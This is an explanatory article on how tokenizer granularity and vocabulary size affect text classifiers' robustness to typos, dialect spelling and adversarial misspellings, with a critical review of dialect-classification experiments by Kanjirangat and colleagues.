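# How Tokenizer Granularity Affects the Robustness of Text Classifiers to Noisy and Adversarial Input

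## Tokenizers, classifiers and kinds of faulty input

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as spam or not spam, positive or negative review, or one of several dialects. In most neural classifiers, a separate component called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, single characters or bytes. The neural network receives only these tokens.

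*Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens, 2025) uses software to add typing errors to standard test questions, producing examples such as "Hjw fo I hie an ehtical hacker?" The classifier has to decide whether this question asks the same thing as another one. A person can work out after a moment that it means "How do I hire an ethical hacker?", but this is harder for the network. "Ethical" is common enough that the tokenizer may well hold it as a single token, which would have appeared many times in the network's training data. "Ehtical" is almost certainly missing from the tokenizer's list, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments, perhaps "eh", "t" and "ical", that mostly occurred inside other words during training. The typing error in "hire" produces "hie", which is a real, if archaic, English word.

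Does token size affect how often a classifier is right when the text contains misspellings, machine transcription errors, spelling that follows no common standard, or changes meant to make the classifier fail? One argument for small tokens is that swapping two letters leaves the other characters of a word unchanged. The argument against them is that a single character carries very little meaning and texts split into characters become very long. Does a tokenizer that suits inconsistent spelling also help against a deliberate attacker?

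### From tokens to a label

The tokenizer's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can produce. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how each token has an integer ID, which selects one row of an embedding table. The network receives that row, a list of numbers, as input.

BERT, a Google model that serves as the base of many classifiers, puts a special classification marker in front of every input (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). After the last layer, the vector C at that marker (768 numbers in the smaller version) represents the whole text. An output layer with a weight matrix W, which has one row per label, computes softmax(CWᵀ) to give each label a probability, and the classifier outputs the most probable label.

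The vocabulary cannot be changed freely after training, because the rows of the embedding table and the layers above them were trained together. With a different tokenizer, the IDs would point to rows that belong to other strings, and a newly added token would have a row of untrained numbers. The table is also a large part of the model. In the smaller BERT, it has 30,000 rows of 768 numbers, or about 23 million of the model's 110 million parameters.

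People who build a classifier usually take a pre-trained model, continue its training on labelled examples (fine-tuning) and keep its tokenizer. In *Optimizing the Size of Subword Vocabularies in Dialect Classification*, Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2023) object that an inherited tokenizer is unlikely to suit languages with little data and no settled spelling. The alternative is to train a model from scratch, which lets them choose the vocabulary but loses what the pre-trained model learned from a much larger body of text.

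### Three ways to build and apply a vocabulary

Subword tokenizers keep frequent words whole and split rare ones. Three algorithms dominate, and each has a building phase that runs once and an applying phase that runs on every input.

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a compression method. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it to words. The algorithm starts from single characters plus an end-of-word mark, counts all adjacent pairs in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats. The final vocabulary size equals the number of starting characters plus the number of merges, so a developer sets it with one number. In their toy example, the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" yield four merges: "r" with the end mark, "l" with "o", "lo" with "w", and "e" with the final "r". Applying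 the same merges to the unseen word "lower" gives two tokens, "low" and a word-final "er". (The typo "lowre" would give "low", "r", "e" and a stray end mark.)

WordPiece, the algorithm in BERT, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it picks the merges that most increase the likelihood of the training text. The survey *Between words and characters* (2021) traces it to Schuster and Nakajima's 2012 work on Japanese and Korean, where a program cannot rely on spaces to find words. WordPiece differs more in how it applies the vocabulary. It takes the longest token that matches the beginning of the word, cuts it off, and repeats this with what remains, as Song, Salcianu and colleagues describe in *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (2020). "Johanson" may become "johan" and "son".

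WordPiece's greedy rule can fail partway through a word. Song and colleagues give a toy vocabulary in which "abcdz" splits into "a", "b", "c" and "dz", but "abcd" has no valid split because no token covers a final "d". WordPiece then discards the three matches it had and replaces the entire word with the unknown token, a placeholder for anything the tokenizer cannot represent. The same happens to "abcz". BERT's real vocabulary contains the ordinary letters, so a plain typo rarely triggers this, but a rare symbol inside a word can.

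Unigram (Kudo, 2018, *Subword Regularization*) instead starts with a large vocabulary of characters and frequent substrings and removes tokens in rounds. Each round assigns every token a probability and estimates how much the likelihood of the training text would fall without that token. It then keeps the tokens whose removal would cause the largest falls, for instance the top 80%, and the rounds continue until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. Single characters are always kept. The probability of a split is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the tokenizer outputs the most probable split.

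Most vocabularies allow many splits of the same string. Kudo lists five for "Hello World". "Hell/o/world" has the IDs 13586, 137, 255, and "H/ello/world" has 320, 7363, 255. A translation model treats them as completely different inputs. The split that a tokenizer produces by default is called the canonical segmentation.

### Word boundaries, unknown characters and vocabulary size

Most tokenizers start with a simpler step called pre-tokenization, which splits the text at spaces and punctuation, and often between letters and digits. The tokenization algorithm then works within each part, so no token can cross a split. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if a pre-tokenizer separates letters from digits, "2day" can never be one token, however often people write it.

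BPE avoids most unknown tokens because it can fall back on single characters. Sennrich and colleagues note two exceptions. The first is a character that never occurred in training. The second is a fragment that occurred in training only as part of a longer one. For example, "safeguar" occurred in their training text only within "safeguard", so the model did not know it as a separate symbol. They found no example of the second exception in their test data. Many newer tokenizers handle the first with byte fallback, which adds the 256 possible byte values to the vocabulary. Any Unicode character can be encoded as a sequence of bytes, so the tokenizer can always represent it.

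A tokenizer is lossless if the exact input can be recovered from its output, which means that different strings always give different token sequences. The software library *SentencePiece* (2018) defines lossless tokenization as preserving the *normalized* text, in which a decorative letter may already have been replaced by a plain one. That loss can be useful for a classifier, whereas replacing a word with the unknown token discards the whole word.

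Vocabulary sizes span three orders of magnitude, as Altıntaş and colleagues document for tokenizers in common use and Devlin and colleagues for the original BERT:

| Tokenizer | Method | Vocabulary size | Characters outside the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | bytes | 259 | none possible |
| BERT | WordPiece | 30,000 | unknown token |
| GPT-2 | BPE | 50,257 | bytes |
| Multilingual BERT | WordPiece | 110,000 | unknown token |
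| Llama 3.2 | BPE | 128,256 | bytes |
| GPT-4o | BPE | 200,000 | bytes |
| XGLM | Unigram | 256,008 | bytes |

Granularity means how large the tokens are, from bytes and characters (fine) to whole words (coarse). In subword tokenizers, it depends mainly on vocabulary size, since a larger vocabulary has room for more whole words. The training text also matters. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "teh", which is more likely to get its own token if the tokenizer was trained on the open web than on edited prose.

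A more direct measure of granularity is the average number of tokens per word in a text. It depends on the text as well as the tokenizer. In an example from Wegmann and colleagues, one vocabulary can keep "doing" whole but split "doin" into "do" and "in". Finer granularity also produces longer token sequences. In the training data that Altıntaş and colleagues used, 100 billion tokens covered about 100 gigabytes of text with ByT5 and about 471 gigabytes with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2, so the average Gemma 2 token covered nearly five bytes.

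### Who or what chooses the change

The same odd spelling can reach a classifier in quite different ways. Knowing what selected the change helps predict how well the classifier will handle it.

Writers who have no standard spelling to follow, such as transcribers of Swiss German speech or people posting in an Arabic dialect, spell by ear or habit, so one word ends up with several spellings. This input is faulty only relative to a tokenizer built on standard text. The spellings vary with region, social group and situation, and they recur, so a classifier trained on such text has a chance to learn them.

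Typing errors are unintentional, but they can follow patterns, as when a Turkish speaker on an English keyboard types "s" for "ş". Researchers often simulate typing errors with random noise, in which a program swaps, deletes or replaces characters without regard to the effect on the classifier. Random noise is easy to generate and control, but it lacks much of the regularity of real typing errors.

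Transcription errors come from machines. Scanning software confuses letters of similar shape. Speech recognition systems output the words they score as most probable, so their mistakes tend to be wrong words spelled correctly. This difference matters for tokenization because a tokenizer may not split a correctly spelled word into fragments.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker chooses because it makes the classifier err. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which carefully chosen typos and word substitutions fooled hate-speech and spam filters. In the paper's own example, a classifier labels a film review containing "This delightful film" positive until an attacker picks a suitable misspelling for each of the three words. The paper allows the attacker one edit in every word of the input. If each word has 50 possible misspellings,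 a ten-word sentence has about 10¹⁷ versions, and the attack succeeds if any one of them fools the classifier.

### Average case and worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier labels correctly. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on altered text, in percentage points. The relative drop divides this by clean accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 72% is a drop of 18 points and a relative drop of 20%. Altıntaş and colleagues report the relative drop to compare models that start from different levels. Both figures are hard to interpret without the clean accuracy, since a classifier that was barely better than guessing has little accuracy to lose.

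Both kinds of drop depend on how the altered text came about. Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for an input and *y* for its correct label, and let **1**[·] equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For random changes, draw an altered input *x̃* from some distribution *r*(*x*) and take the average:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{random}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim r(x)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]$$

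For an attacker, fix a set *B*(*x*) of allowed changes and take the worst result within it. Jones and colleagues define robust accuracy this way:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{robust}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\min_{\tilde{x}\in B(x)}\;\mathbf{1}[f(\tilde{x})=y]$$

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which the classifier labels every allowed version correctly. If random changes are drawn from the same set of versions, robust accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy under random noise, and it can be far lower. For example, if each input has 1,000 equally likely misspellings and the classifier mislabels three of them, accuracy under random noise is 99.7% but robust accuracy is zero.

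Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, describe the same contrast in terms of training objectives and propose a middle course that counts an input as a failure only if more than a chosen share of the possible changes to it cause an error. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, note that state-of-the-art classifiers are vulnerable to worst-case changes yet relatively robust to random noise. They explain this by the curvature of the boundary between classes. Edits to text are discrete jumps, so applying this explanation to misspellings would require further argument.

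Robust accuracy is also hard to measure. Nobody can run a classifier on 10¹⁷ versions of a sentence, so researchers normally search for a version that the classifier gets wrong and report accuracy against what they find. Jones and colleagues stress that this gives only an upper bound, possibly a loose one, because the search may miss versions that would have fooled the classifier. Robust accuracy also depends on which edits are allowed, so a figure for one edit per word is not directly comparable with a figure for one edit per sentence.

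### Labels that survive a respelling and labels that do not

All these measures keep the label *y* fixed while the text changes, which is reasonable for sentiment or topic. A film review stays positive when its author types "delihgtful", and a question about hiring a hacker is the same question in British or American spelling.

It is much less reasonable when the label depends on the spelling. One example, from Wegmann and colleagues, is authorship verification, where a writer's choice of "learned" or "learnt" is evidence of who wrote the text. Dialect classification is similar. According to Kanjirangat and colleagues, it relies on surface features such as distinctive prefixes, suffixes or clusters of sounds, which appear only occasionally in sentences that might otherwise look the same in two dialects.

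A tokenizer that gave every variant of a word the same tokens would therefore help a sentiment classifier but remove the differences that a dialect classifier relies on. The allowed set *B*(*x*) is also a problem for dialect classification, because changing one suffix in a short Swiss German sentence may produce a correct sentence from another canton. A classifier that changes its answer in that case has not made a mistake.

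## What one changed character does to the tokens

A BPE tokenizer with only three merges can show the basic problem. Suppose it merges "f" with "r", then "e" with "e", then "fr" with "ee", in that order. Given "free", it forms "fr" and "ee", then joins them into the single token "free". Swapping the two middle letters gives "fere", where the "f" is not directly before the "r" and the two "e"s are not adjacent. None of the merges applies, so the word stays as four single-letter tokens and shares no tokens with the original.

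A tokenizer with no merges splits "free" and "fere" into four letters each. They differ only in the second and third letters, so half of the network's input for this word is unchanged.

Coarse tokens therefore lose more information per edit, but they make correct text easier for the network to process. The token "free" has its own row in the embedding table, which training has adjusted to the contexts where the word appears. Thousands of unrelated words share the row for the letter "f", so a network that receives letters has to combine them into words itself, even when the spelling is correct.

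Between these extremes, the damage depends on where the edit falls. With only the first two merges, "free" becomes "fr" and "ee". Changing the third letter, as in "frae", leaves "fr" intact, while swapping the second and third letters, as in "fere", destroys both tokens. An extra letter at the end does the least harm, since "frees" becomes "free" and "s" even with all three merges.

### How often the original tokens survive

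Real tokenizers behave the same way. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) give the example of "inspird", a typo for "inspire", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "ins", "pi" and "rd". It splits "robustness" into "robust" and "ness", and the typo "robustnesss" only adds an "s" token. Insertions did the least damage of the typo types they tested, and they suggest this is because an insertion sometimes barely changes the tokens.

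Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, measured how often a typo leaves none of a word's original tokens. They took adjectives from a list of positive and negative words and made one typing error in each, either by swapping two inner letters or by replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard. With BERT's tokenizer, about half of the typos left no original token. These were made up of 36% of all typos, which fell in words that had been a single token, and another 14%, which fell in words of several tokens. The share that left no original token was 58% for RoBERTa and 51% for ALBERT, two later models of the same family.

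Among emphatic spellings from Twitter, such as "hilariousss", between 22% and 31% kept every original token and only added new ones, mostly at the end. But 61% to 70% lost a whole-word token, as when "taaasty" becomes "ta", "aa" and "sty".

### Misspellings that have their own token

A larger vocabulary does not always split a misspelling into more pieces. Wegmann and colleagues tokenized "teh", a common typo for "the", with BPE vocabularies of five sizes. With a vocabulary of 500 tokens, it becomes "t", "e" and "h". With 4,000 or 32,000, it becomes "te" and "h". With 64,000 or more, it is a single token.

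Rare but correctly spelled words also split. "Jumper", the British word for a sweater, is four tokens with a vocabulary of 500 and a single token with a vocabulary of 64,000. The tokenizer's training text can also affect whether a word stays whole. In another comparison by Wegmann and colleagues, a vocabulary built on Twitter keeps "lmao" whole but splits "precursor" into three tokens, while one built on Wikipedia does the reverse.

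A token for "teh" has no more in common with the token for "the" than the fragments "te" and "h" do. Its advantage is that the network can learn what it means. If "teh" is frequent enough to get its own token, it probably also occurs often in the network's training text, in places where "the" would normally appear, so its row in the embedding table can come to resemble the row for "the".

This only works for frequent misspellings, and an attacker can choose a rare one. A vocabulary cannot include them all. The word "miserable" has 389 misspellings under the rules that Jones and colleagues use, which allow one edit per word and protect the first and last letters. At that rate, the misspellings of about 330 words would fill a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

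### Counting what an attacker can reach

An attacker can produce 50 different strings from "free" by replacing one of its two inner letters with another lowercase letter. There are 25 possible replacements for the "r" and 25 for the first "e".

A lossless tokenizer by definition turns these 50 strings into 50 different token sequences, whether its tokens are single letters or larger pieces. However, if a word-level tokenizer with an unknown token has "free" and "flee" in its vocabulary but none of the other strings, "flee" keeps its own token and the other 49 strings all become the unknown token.

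| Tokenizer | Tokens for "free" | Original tokens left after one replacement | Different sequences from the 50 strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters only | f, r, e, e | 3 of 4 | 50 |
| First two merges | fr, ee | 1 of 2 | 50 |
| All three merges | free | 0 of 1 | 50 |
| Word list with unknown token | free | 0 of 1 | 2 |

Granularity changes how far an edit moves the input (third column), but only a lossy mapping changes how many options the attacker has (fourth column).

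Jones and colleagues count 431,842,320 versions of "the movie was miserable", the product of 78 versions of "the", 182 of "movie", 78 of "was" and 390 of "miserable", including the unaltered word in each case. A lossless tokenizer gives each version a different token sequence. A word list would produce only 16 sequences if no misspelling were another word on the list, because each position would hold either the original word or the unknown token. The true number is somewhat higher because "the" can become "tie" and "was" can become "ways".

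The number of options matters because an attacker needs only one that works. If a classifier had a 1% chance of error on each token sequence, independently of the others, it would get all 50 sequences right about 61% of the time. With only two sequences, it would get both right about 98% of the time. Errors on similar inputs are not independent, so the gap is probably smaller in practice. The number of options also doesn't determine whether any particular sequence causes an error. A word list leaves the attacker few options, but one of them is to turn "miserable" into the unknown token, which removes the word that decides the label.

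The number of possible edits helps explain why two studies appear to conflict over insertions. Sun and colleagues found them the least harmful type of typo, whereas Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, found them the most harmful. Pruthi and colleagues let an attacker try every allowed edit of a given type and keep one that worked. "Miserable" has 201 possible insertions between its first and last letters, but only seven deletions and six swaps. Even if a typical insertion does little damage to the tokens, the attacker has many more chances to find one that works. In their results, the attacks rank from most to least harmful in the same order as the number of options: insertions, replacements by neighbouring keys, deletions and swaps.

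### Sensitivity

Pruthi and colleagues turned this count into a measure, which they call sensitivity. Their defence places a word recognizer *W* in front of the classifier, a separate network that tries to restore each misspelled word. The function *V* then converts the restored text into the classifier's input format. For a sentence *s* with altered versions *s*′₁ to *s*′ₙ, sensitivity is the share of these versions that remain distinct after both steps, averaged over sentences:

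$$S_{W,V} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

Here #ᵤ counts the different results. Without a word recognizer, a lossless tokenizer has the maximum sensitivity, 100%. In the "free" example, the word list has a sensitivity of 2/50, or 4%.

To measure sensitivity, they picked one word at random in each sentence, generated every possible misspelling of a given type, and ran all the versions through the recognizer. When the recognizer cannot identify a word, one variant of the defence passes the misspelling on unchanged. With all edit types mixed, this variant had a sensitivity of 11.3% in front of a word-level classifier and 30.3% in front of one that reads characters or word pieces. For insertions alone, the figures were 0.8% and 19.2%. The recognizer was the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the unknown token. Characters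 and word pieces share a single figure because both represent different strings differently, as the counting argument predicts.

Low sensitivity can conflict with accurate correction. Another variant replaces every word it doesn't recognize with the neutral word "a", which lowers sensitivity to 11.3% for all input formats but gets 10.6% of words wrong. A variant that consults a second recognizer with a larger vocabulary gets only 6.9% wrong, but its sensitivity is 14.7% with characters or word pieces. The neutral-word variant protected better against most of the attacks tested, even though it corrected fewer words. The paper concludes that sensitivity mattered more than the error rate among the variants compared, all of which had fairly low error rates.

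### Stability and fidelity

A tokenizer that mapped every text to the same token would have the lowest possible sensitivity, but it would be useless because a classifier couldn't distinguish one text from another. Jones and colleagues describe this conflict with two quantities. Stability is high when a word and its misspellings get the same code, and fidelity is high when different words get different codes.

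Their method sorts a list of frequent words into clusters and replaces each word with the code of its cluster. A misspelling gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. Let *ρ*(*w*) be the relative frequency of word *w*, *B*(*w*) the set containing *w* and its allowed misspellings, and *π* the function that assigns codes. The codes an attacker can reach from *w*, and the stability of a clustering *C*, are then

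$$B_\pi(w)=\{\pi(\tilde w):\tilde w\in B(w)\},\qquad \text{Stab}(C)=-\sum_{i}\rho(w_i)\,|B_\pi(w_i)|$$

The best possible stability is −1, when every word has a single reachable code. For fidelity, each word gets a vector *v* with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere, and each cluster gets the frequency-weighted average *μ* of its words' vectors. Fidelity falls as words move away from the average of their cluster *c*(*i*):

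$$\text{Fid}(C)=-\sum_{i}\rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

The method looks for a clustering with a high value of

$$\Phi(C)=\gamma\,\text{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}(C)$$

where *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of fidelity.

Suppose a language has only two words, "free" (90% of all text) and "flee" (10%). If each has its own code, fidelity is 0, its best value. But an attacker can turn either word into the other, so each word can lead to both codes, and stability is −2. Merging the words raises stability to −1 and lowers fidelity to −0.18, which is worthwhile whenever *γ* is below about 0.85. If the words were equally common, merging would lower fidelity to −0.5 and would be worthwhile only when *γ* is below about 0.67. The method therefore merges a rare word into a common one more readily than it merges two common words. Jones and colleagues chose *γ* = 0.3, which favours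 stability.

A lossless tokenizer has perfect fidelity and very poor stability at any vocabulary size. An unknown token improves stability but discards all information about which word the writer meant. Clustering keeps some of that information by giving "misreable" the same code as "miserable". With this clustering, 66% of the test sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews, had only one reachable code sequence, so no allowed misspelling could change the classifier's answer. The share was 25% in RTE, a test of whether one text follows from another. The clustering also lowered the classifiers' accuracy on clean text.

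The fidelity formula sums only over words on the list, so it doesn't penalize giving an unlisted regional spelling the same code as a standard word, even if that spelling is the only evidence of the dialect.

### From tokens to internal representations

A classifier chooses a label from what its layers compute, and those layers may bring two very different token sequences back together. Token overlap is then a poor guide to the effect of a typo. *In what follows, a representation is the list of numbers that a layer computes at one token's position.*

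Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested this on Llama 2 7B, a text-generating model with 32 layers. They randomly split words that are normally one token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they checked whether the representation at the last piece was closer to the original word's row in the embedding table than to any other row. Around the middle of the network, this was true of more than 80% of the words. They then repeated the test on words misspelled by swapping, deleting or inserting a letter. The figure fell to about 40%, and a third of the misspelled words did not match the original at any layer.

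The original token was usually gone in both tests, so a count of surviving tokens would show little difference between them. Yet the model recovered about twice as many of the correctly spelled words as of the misspelled ones. This result supports part of the case against coarse tokens, because the model did not recover most misspelled words at any one layer. But it also shows that a model can recover a word even when none of its original tokens survive.

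Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced how this reassembly works. In Llama 2 7B, an early layer passes a weak signal from the earlier piece of a word to the last piece, then combines it with the last piece's own representation. Words split into more pieces need more layers, but the increase levels off. The model had mostly assembled two-piece words by layer 2 and six-piece words by layer 6. Assembling small tokens thus takes up part of the network, though not a large part at these lengths.

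Whether a model can reassemble a split word depends on more than the number of pieces. Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into two pieces in two different ways. After "ad" and "vanced", the model's predictions for the next word were almost the same as after the intact word. After "advance" and "d", it predicted continuations such as "raft", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word. The second split did worse even though it preserved a meaningful word. Busigin and Pinter measured success by comparing the split word's representation with the intact word's, and they acknowledge that a model might represent the meaning in a form this comparison would miss. They did not test misspellings.

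A small change in the tokens can also cause a large change inside the model. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) points out that many character-level networks detect short sequences of letters, and that a typo that breaks these sequences can radically change a word's representation. For example, "free" contains the three-letter sequences "fre" and "ree", while "fere" contains "fer" and "ere". The two words have half their letters in the same place but share no three-letter sequence.

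The most direct evidence for classifiers comes from Li and colleagues. They compared the representations of each misspelled word and its correct form by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. They also checked whether a sentiment classifier still labelled the word correctly after the typo, using only words it had labelled correctly before. Each cell below gives the similarity and then the accuracy.

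| Effect of the typo | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys a whole-word token | 0.34; 59% | 0.55; 60% | 0.40; 59% |
| Destroys all of several tokens | 0.41; 66% | 0.65; 57% | 0.47; 61% |
| Leaves some original tokens | 0.58; 79% | 0.75; 74% | 0.61; 75% |

Accuracy was highest in all three models when some tokens survived. When none did, it was not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. This is good support for the basic argument about overlap, but similarity is a less reliable guide to accuracy than it looks. In BERT, the correctly spelled words had an average similarity of 0.69 to the unrelated word "the", higher than their similarity to their own misspellings in any row. The classifier still labelled 79% of the words in the last row correctly.

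The position of new tokens also affects accuracy. Among emphatic spellings that kept every original token, BERT's accuracy was 91% when the extra tokens came at the end and 74% when they fell between the original ones. Counting the surviving tokens would not reveal this difference, because every original token survives in both cases.

These comparisons cannot show which vocabulary size is best. The rows of the table contain different words: those with a single token tend to be common and short, while those that keep some tokens after a typo tend to be longer, and one wrong letter leaves more of a long word readable. The classifiers also labeled each word alone, without a sentence that might have made up for the typo. The three models differ in size and training text as well as in their tokenizers, so a gap between them could have several causes. Isolating the effect of granularity requires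 training the same network with vocabularies of different sizes and testing every version on the same text.

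## Vocabulary-size experiments on inconsistently written dialects

Kanjirangat and colleagues repeatedly trained the same small networks to classify dialects, changing only the vocabulary each time. They then compared the best results with those of pre-trained BERT models, which kept their original vocabularies.

The paper concludes that a network trained from scratch with a well-chosen vocabulary beats the pre-trained models when the writing is highly inconsistent, but that the pre-trained models win regardless of vocabulary when it is fairly consistent. The scores support this conclusion less strongly than its wording suggests, and dialect classification is also an awkward task for studying robustness.

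### The five datasets

The main study uses two sets of speech transcripts, which the authors treat as inconsistently written, and two sets of text that people wrote themselves. They added a set of tweets as an extra test. In the last column, a word type is a distinct word, however often it occurs.

| Dataset | Text | Labels | Training texts | Characters | Word types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDI | Swiss German transcripts | 4 | 14,647 | 30 | 15,041 |
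| ADI | Arabic transcripts | 5 | 14,591 | 52 | 43,150 |
| ILI | Indo-Aryan sentences, mainly from literature | 5 | 68,453 | 209 | 115,766 |
| AOC | Arabic reader comments on newspaper sites | 4 | 86,541 | 158 | 171,184 |
| NADI | Arabic tweets | 18 | 20,398 | 445 | 56,163 |

The GDI labels are Basel, Bern, Lucerne and Zurich. ILI covers Hindi and the related languages Braj Bhasha, Awadhi, Bhojpuri and Magahi. The Arabic labels are broad regions in ADI and AOC, and countries in NADI.

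Kanjirangat and colleagues used the source of each dataset's text to decide whether it was inconsistently written. They did not count how many spellings each word has, so there is no measure of how much the two groups differ in consistency. The groups also differ in size, since each transcript set has only about a fifth as many training texts as ILI or AOC. Pre-trained models usually have their biggest advantage when there is little labelled data, so size alone would probably have favoured them on the transcripts, the opposite of what the study reports.

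### How the vocabulary sweep works

The experiments used SentencePiece to build Unigram and BPE vocabularies for each dataset. Vocabulary sizes started at the number of characters in the training text and rose in steps of 100 to about 1,000, then in steps of 1,000 up to a limit of 0.4 × |V|, where |V| is the number of word types. The limit is about 6,016 for GDI (0.4 × 15,041), which allows roughly 15 sizes per algorithm, and 68,473 for AOC.

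The factor of 0.4 comes from a 2019 study by Sabrina Mielke and colleagues, who trained language models on European Parliament proceedings in 21 languages. BPE vocabularies of this relative size made the text easiest to predict. Dialect classifiers worked best with much smaller vocabularies: the best had 21% as many tokens as word types on ADI, 13% on GDI, 5% on AOC and 0.3% on ILI.

The researchers trained a new classifier for each vocabulary size and kept the one that did best on a development set of labelled texts held back from training. They then scored that classifier on a separate test set. This procedure is sound because picking the best of 15 sizes on the test set would have inflated the result.

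Their main classifier is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Its first layer slides 256 filters along the token sequence, each of which detects a pattern in ten neighbouring tokens. Three more layers, with filters of width seven, five and three, detect patterns in the previous layer's output. The network then keeps only each filter's strongest response, wherever it occurred in the sentence, and two final layers turn these responses into a label. This design suits the task because a single suffix may be all that separates two dialects.

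The comparison models were English BERT and multilingual BERT, both fine-tuned on every dataset. The comparison also included more specialized models where these existed: German and Swiss German BERT for GDI, IndicTransformers for ILI, and two Arabic models for the Arabic sets.

The study reports F-scores instead of accuracy. For each label, precision *P* is the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of the texts belonging to that label that the classifier finds. The F-score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The study averages it over the labels with equal weight, so a rare dialect counts as much as a common one.

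### Results

These are the CNN's test scores in per cent, with the best vocabulary size in brackets, next to those of the best pre-trained model for each dataset.

| Dataset | Characters | Unigram | BPE | Words | Best pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDI | 58 | 61.9 (2,030) | 59.7 (3,030) | 57 | 61.1, English BERT |
| ADI | 37 | 47.2 (9,052) | 44.2 (952) | 45 | 41.1, AraBERT |
| ILI | 78 | 84.8 (709) | 87.7 (309) | 85 | 88.1, IndicTransformers |
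| AOC | 68 | 73.2 (8,058) | 72.4 (4,058) | 70 | 77.1, AraBERT |
| NADI | 13.3 | 16.2 (20,045) | 16.7 (7,045) | 16 | 26.1, Multi-dialect-Arabic-BERT |

The better of the two subword vocabularies beats both characters and words on every dataset, but it is less clear which vocabulary size produced the word scores. The paper reports trying word vocabularies of 2,000 to 20,000 and settling on 2,000, with an unknown token for all other words. However, its results table lists the full number of word types as the vocabulary size, for example 15,041 for GDI.

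A vocabulary of 2,000 words covers barely 1% of the word types in AOC. A classifier with that vocabulary would receive the unknown token in place of nearly every rare spelling, including spellings that mark a dialect. If the experiments used this vocabulary, the word scores partly reflect the information lost to the unknown token and are not a clean test of large tokens.

The ILI result is also odd because the best BPE vocabulary has 309 tokens, only 100 more than the character vocabulary, yet scores almost ten points higher. A hundred merges of very common letter pairs can affect a lot of text, so they may explain the gain. The gain could also come from another difference between the set-ups, such as how they treat spaces.

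### Does inconsistent spelling make vocabulary size matter more?

If tuning the vocabulary size were especially useful for inconsistent writing, it should improve scores more on GDI and ADI. The following differences come from the scores above.

| Dataset | Writing | Best subword minus characters | Best subword minus words | Best subword minus pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDI | inconsistent | 3.9 | 4.9 | +0.8 |
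| ADI | inconsistent | 10.2 | 2.2 | +6.1 |
| ILI | more consistent | 9.7 | 2.7 | −0.4 |
| AOC | more consistent | 5.2 | 3.2 | −3.9 |
| NADI | more consistent | 3.4 | 0.7 | −9.4 |

The gain over characters is nearly the same on ADI and ILI, which belong to different groups, and GDI, a transcript set, gains less than AOC. The gain over words is largest on GDI, but ADI gains less than either ILI or AOC. These columns therefore show no consistent sign that inconsistent writing makes vocabulary size more important. The paper's claim that vocabulary size does not seem to matter much for the more consistent sets is hard to reconcile with a ten-point gain on ILI.

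The two groups differ only in the last column. That column compares networks that differ in design and pre-training as well as vocabulary, so any interaction is between the type of writing and how useful a pre-trained model is.

The appendix contains scores for two other networks, a second CNN and a recurrent network that processes tokens in order. Across all three networks and five datasets, subword tokens beat both characters and words in nine of 15 combinations: five of six on the transcripts and four of nine on the other datasets. This mildly supports the authors' claim, although one of the five wins on the transcripts is by only 0.2 points.

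The appendix also makes the main scores look less certain. It lists the main CNN's AOC scores as 73.3 with characters and 65.6 with words, while the results table lists 68 and 70. At 73.3, characters slightly beat the best subword vocabulary on that dataset. The recurrent network scored 75.5 on AOC with whole words, higher than any CNN score. For NADI, the appendix swaps the two algorithms' best vocabulary sizes.

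Unigram did better than BPE on both transcript sets, by 2.2 and 3.0 points, while BPE did better on ILI and NADI. Kanjirangat and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that BPE is sensitive to noise in the data. That may be right, but AOC doesn't fit the pattern, and telling a two-point difference from chance would take repeated training runs.

### How solid are the wins over pre-trained models?

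Each setting has one reported score. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights, so repeating a run with the same settings normally gives a slightly different score. Some scores in the appendix look like the results of failed runs. On GDI, where guessing among four labels would score about 25, the recurrent network scored 59.2 with Unigram tokens but 28 with BPE tokens, and the second CNN scored 25 with words.

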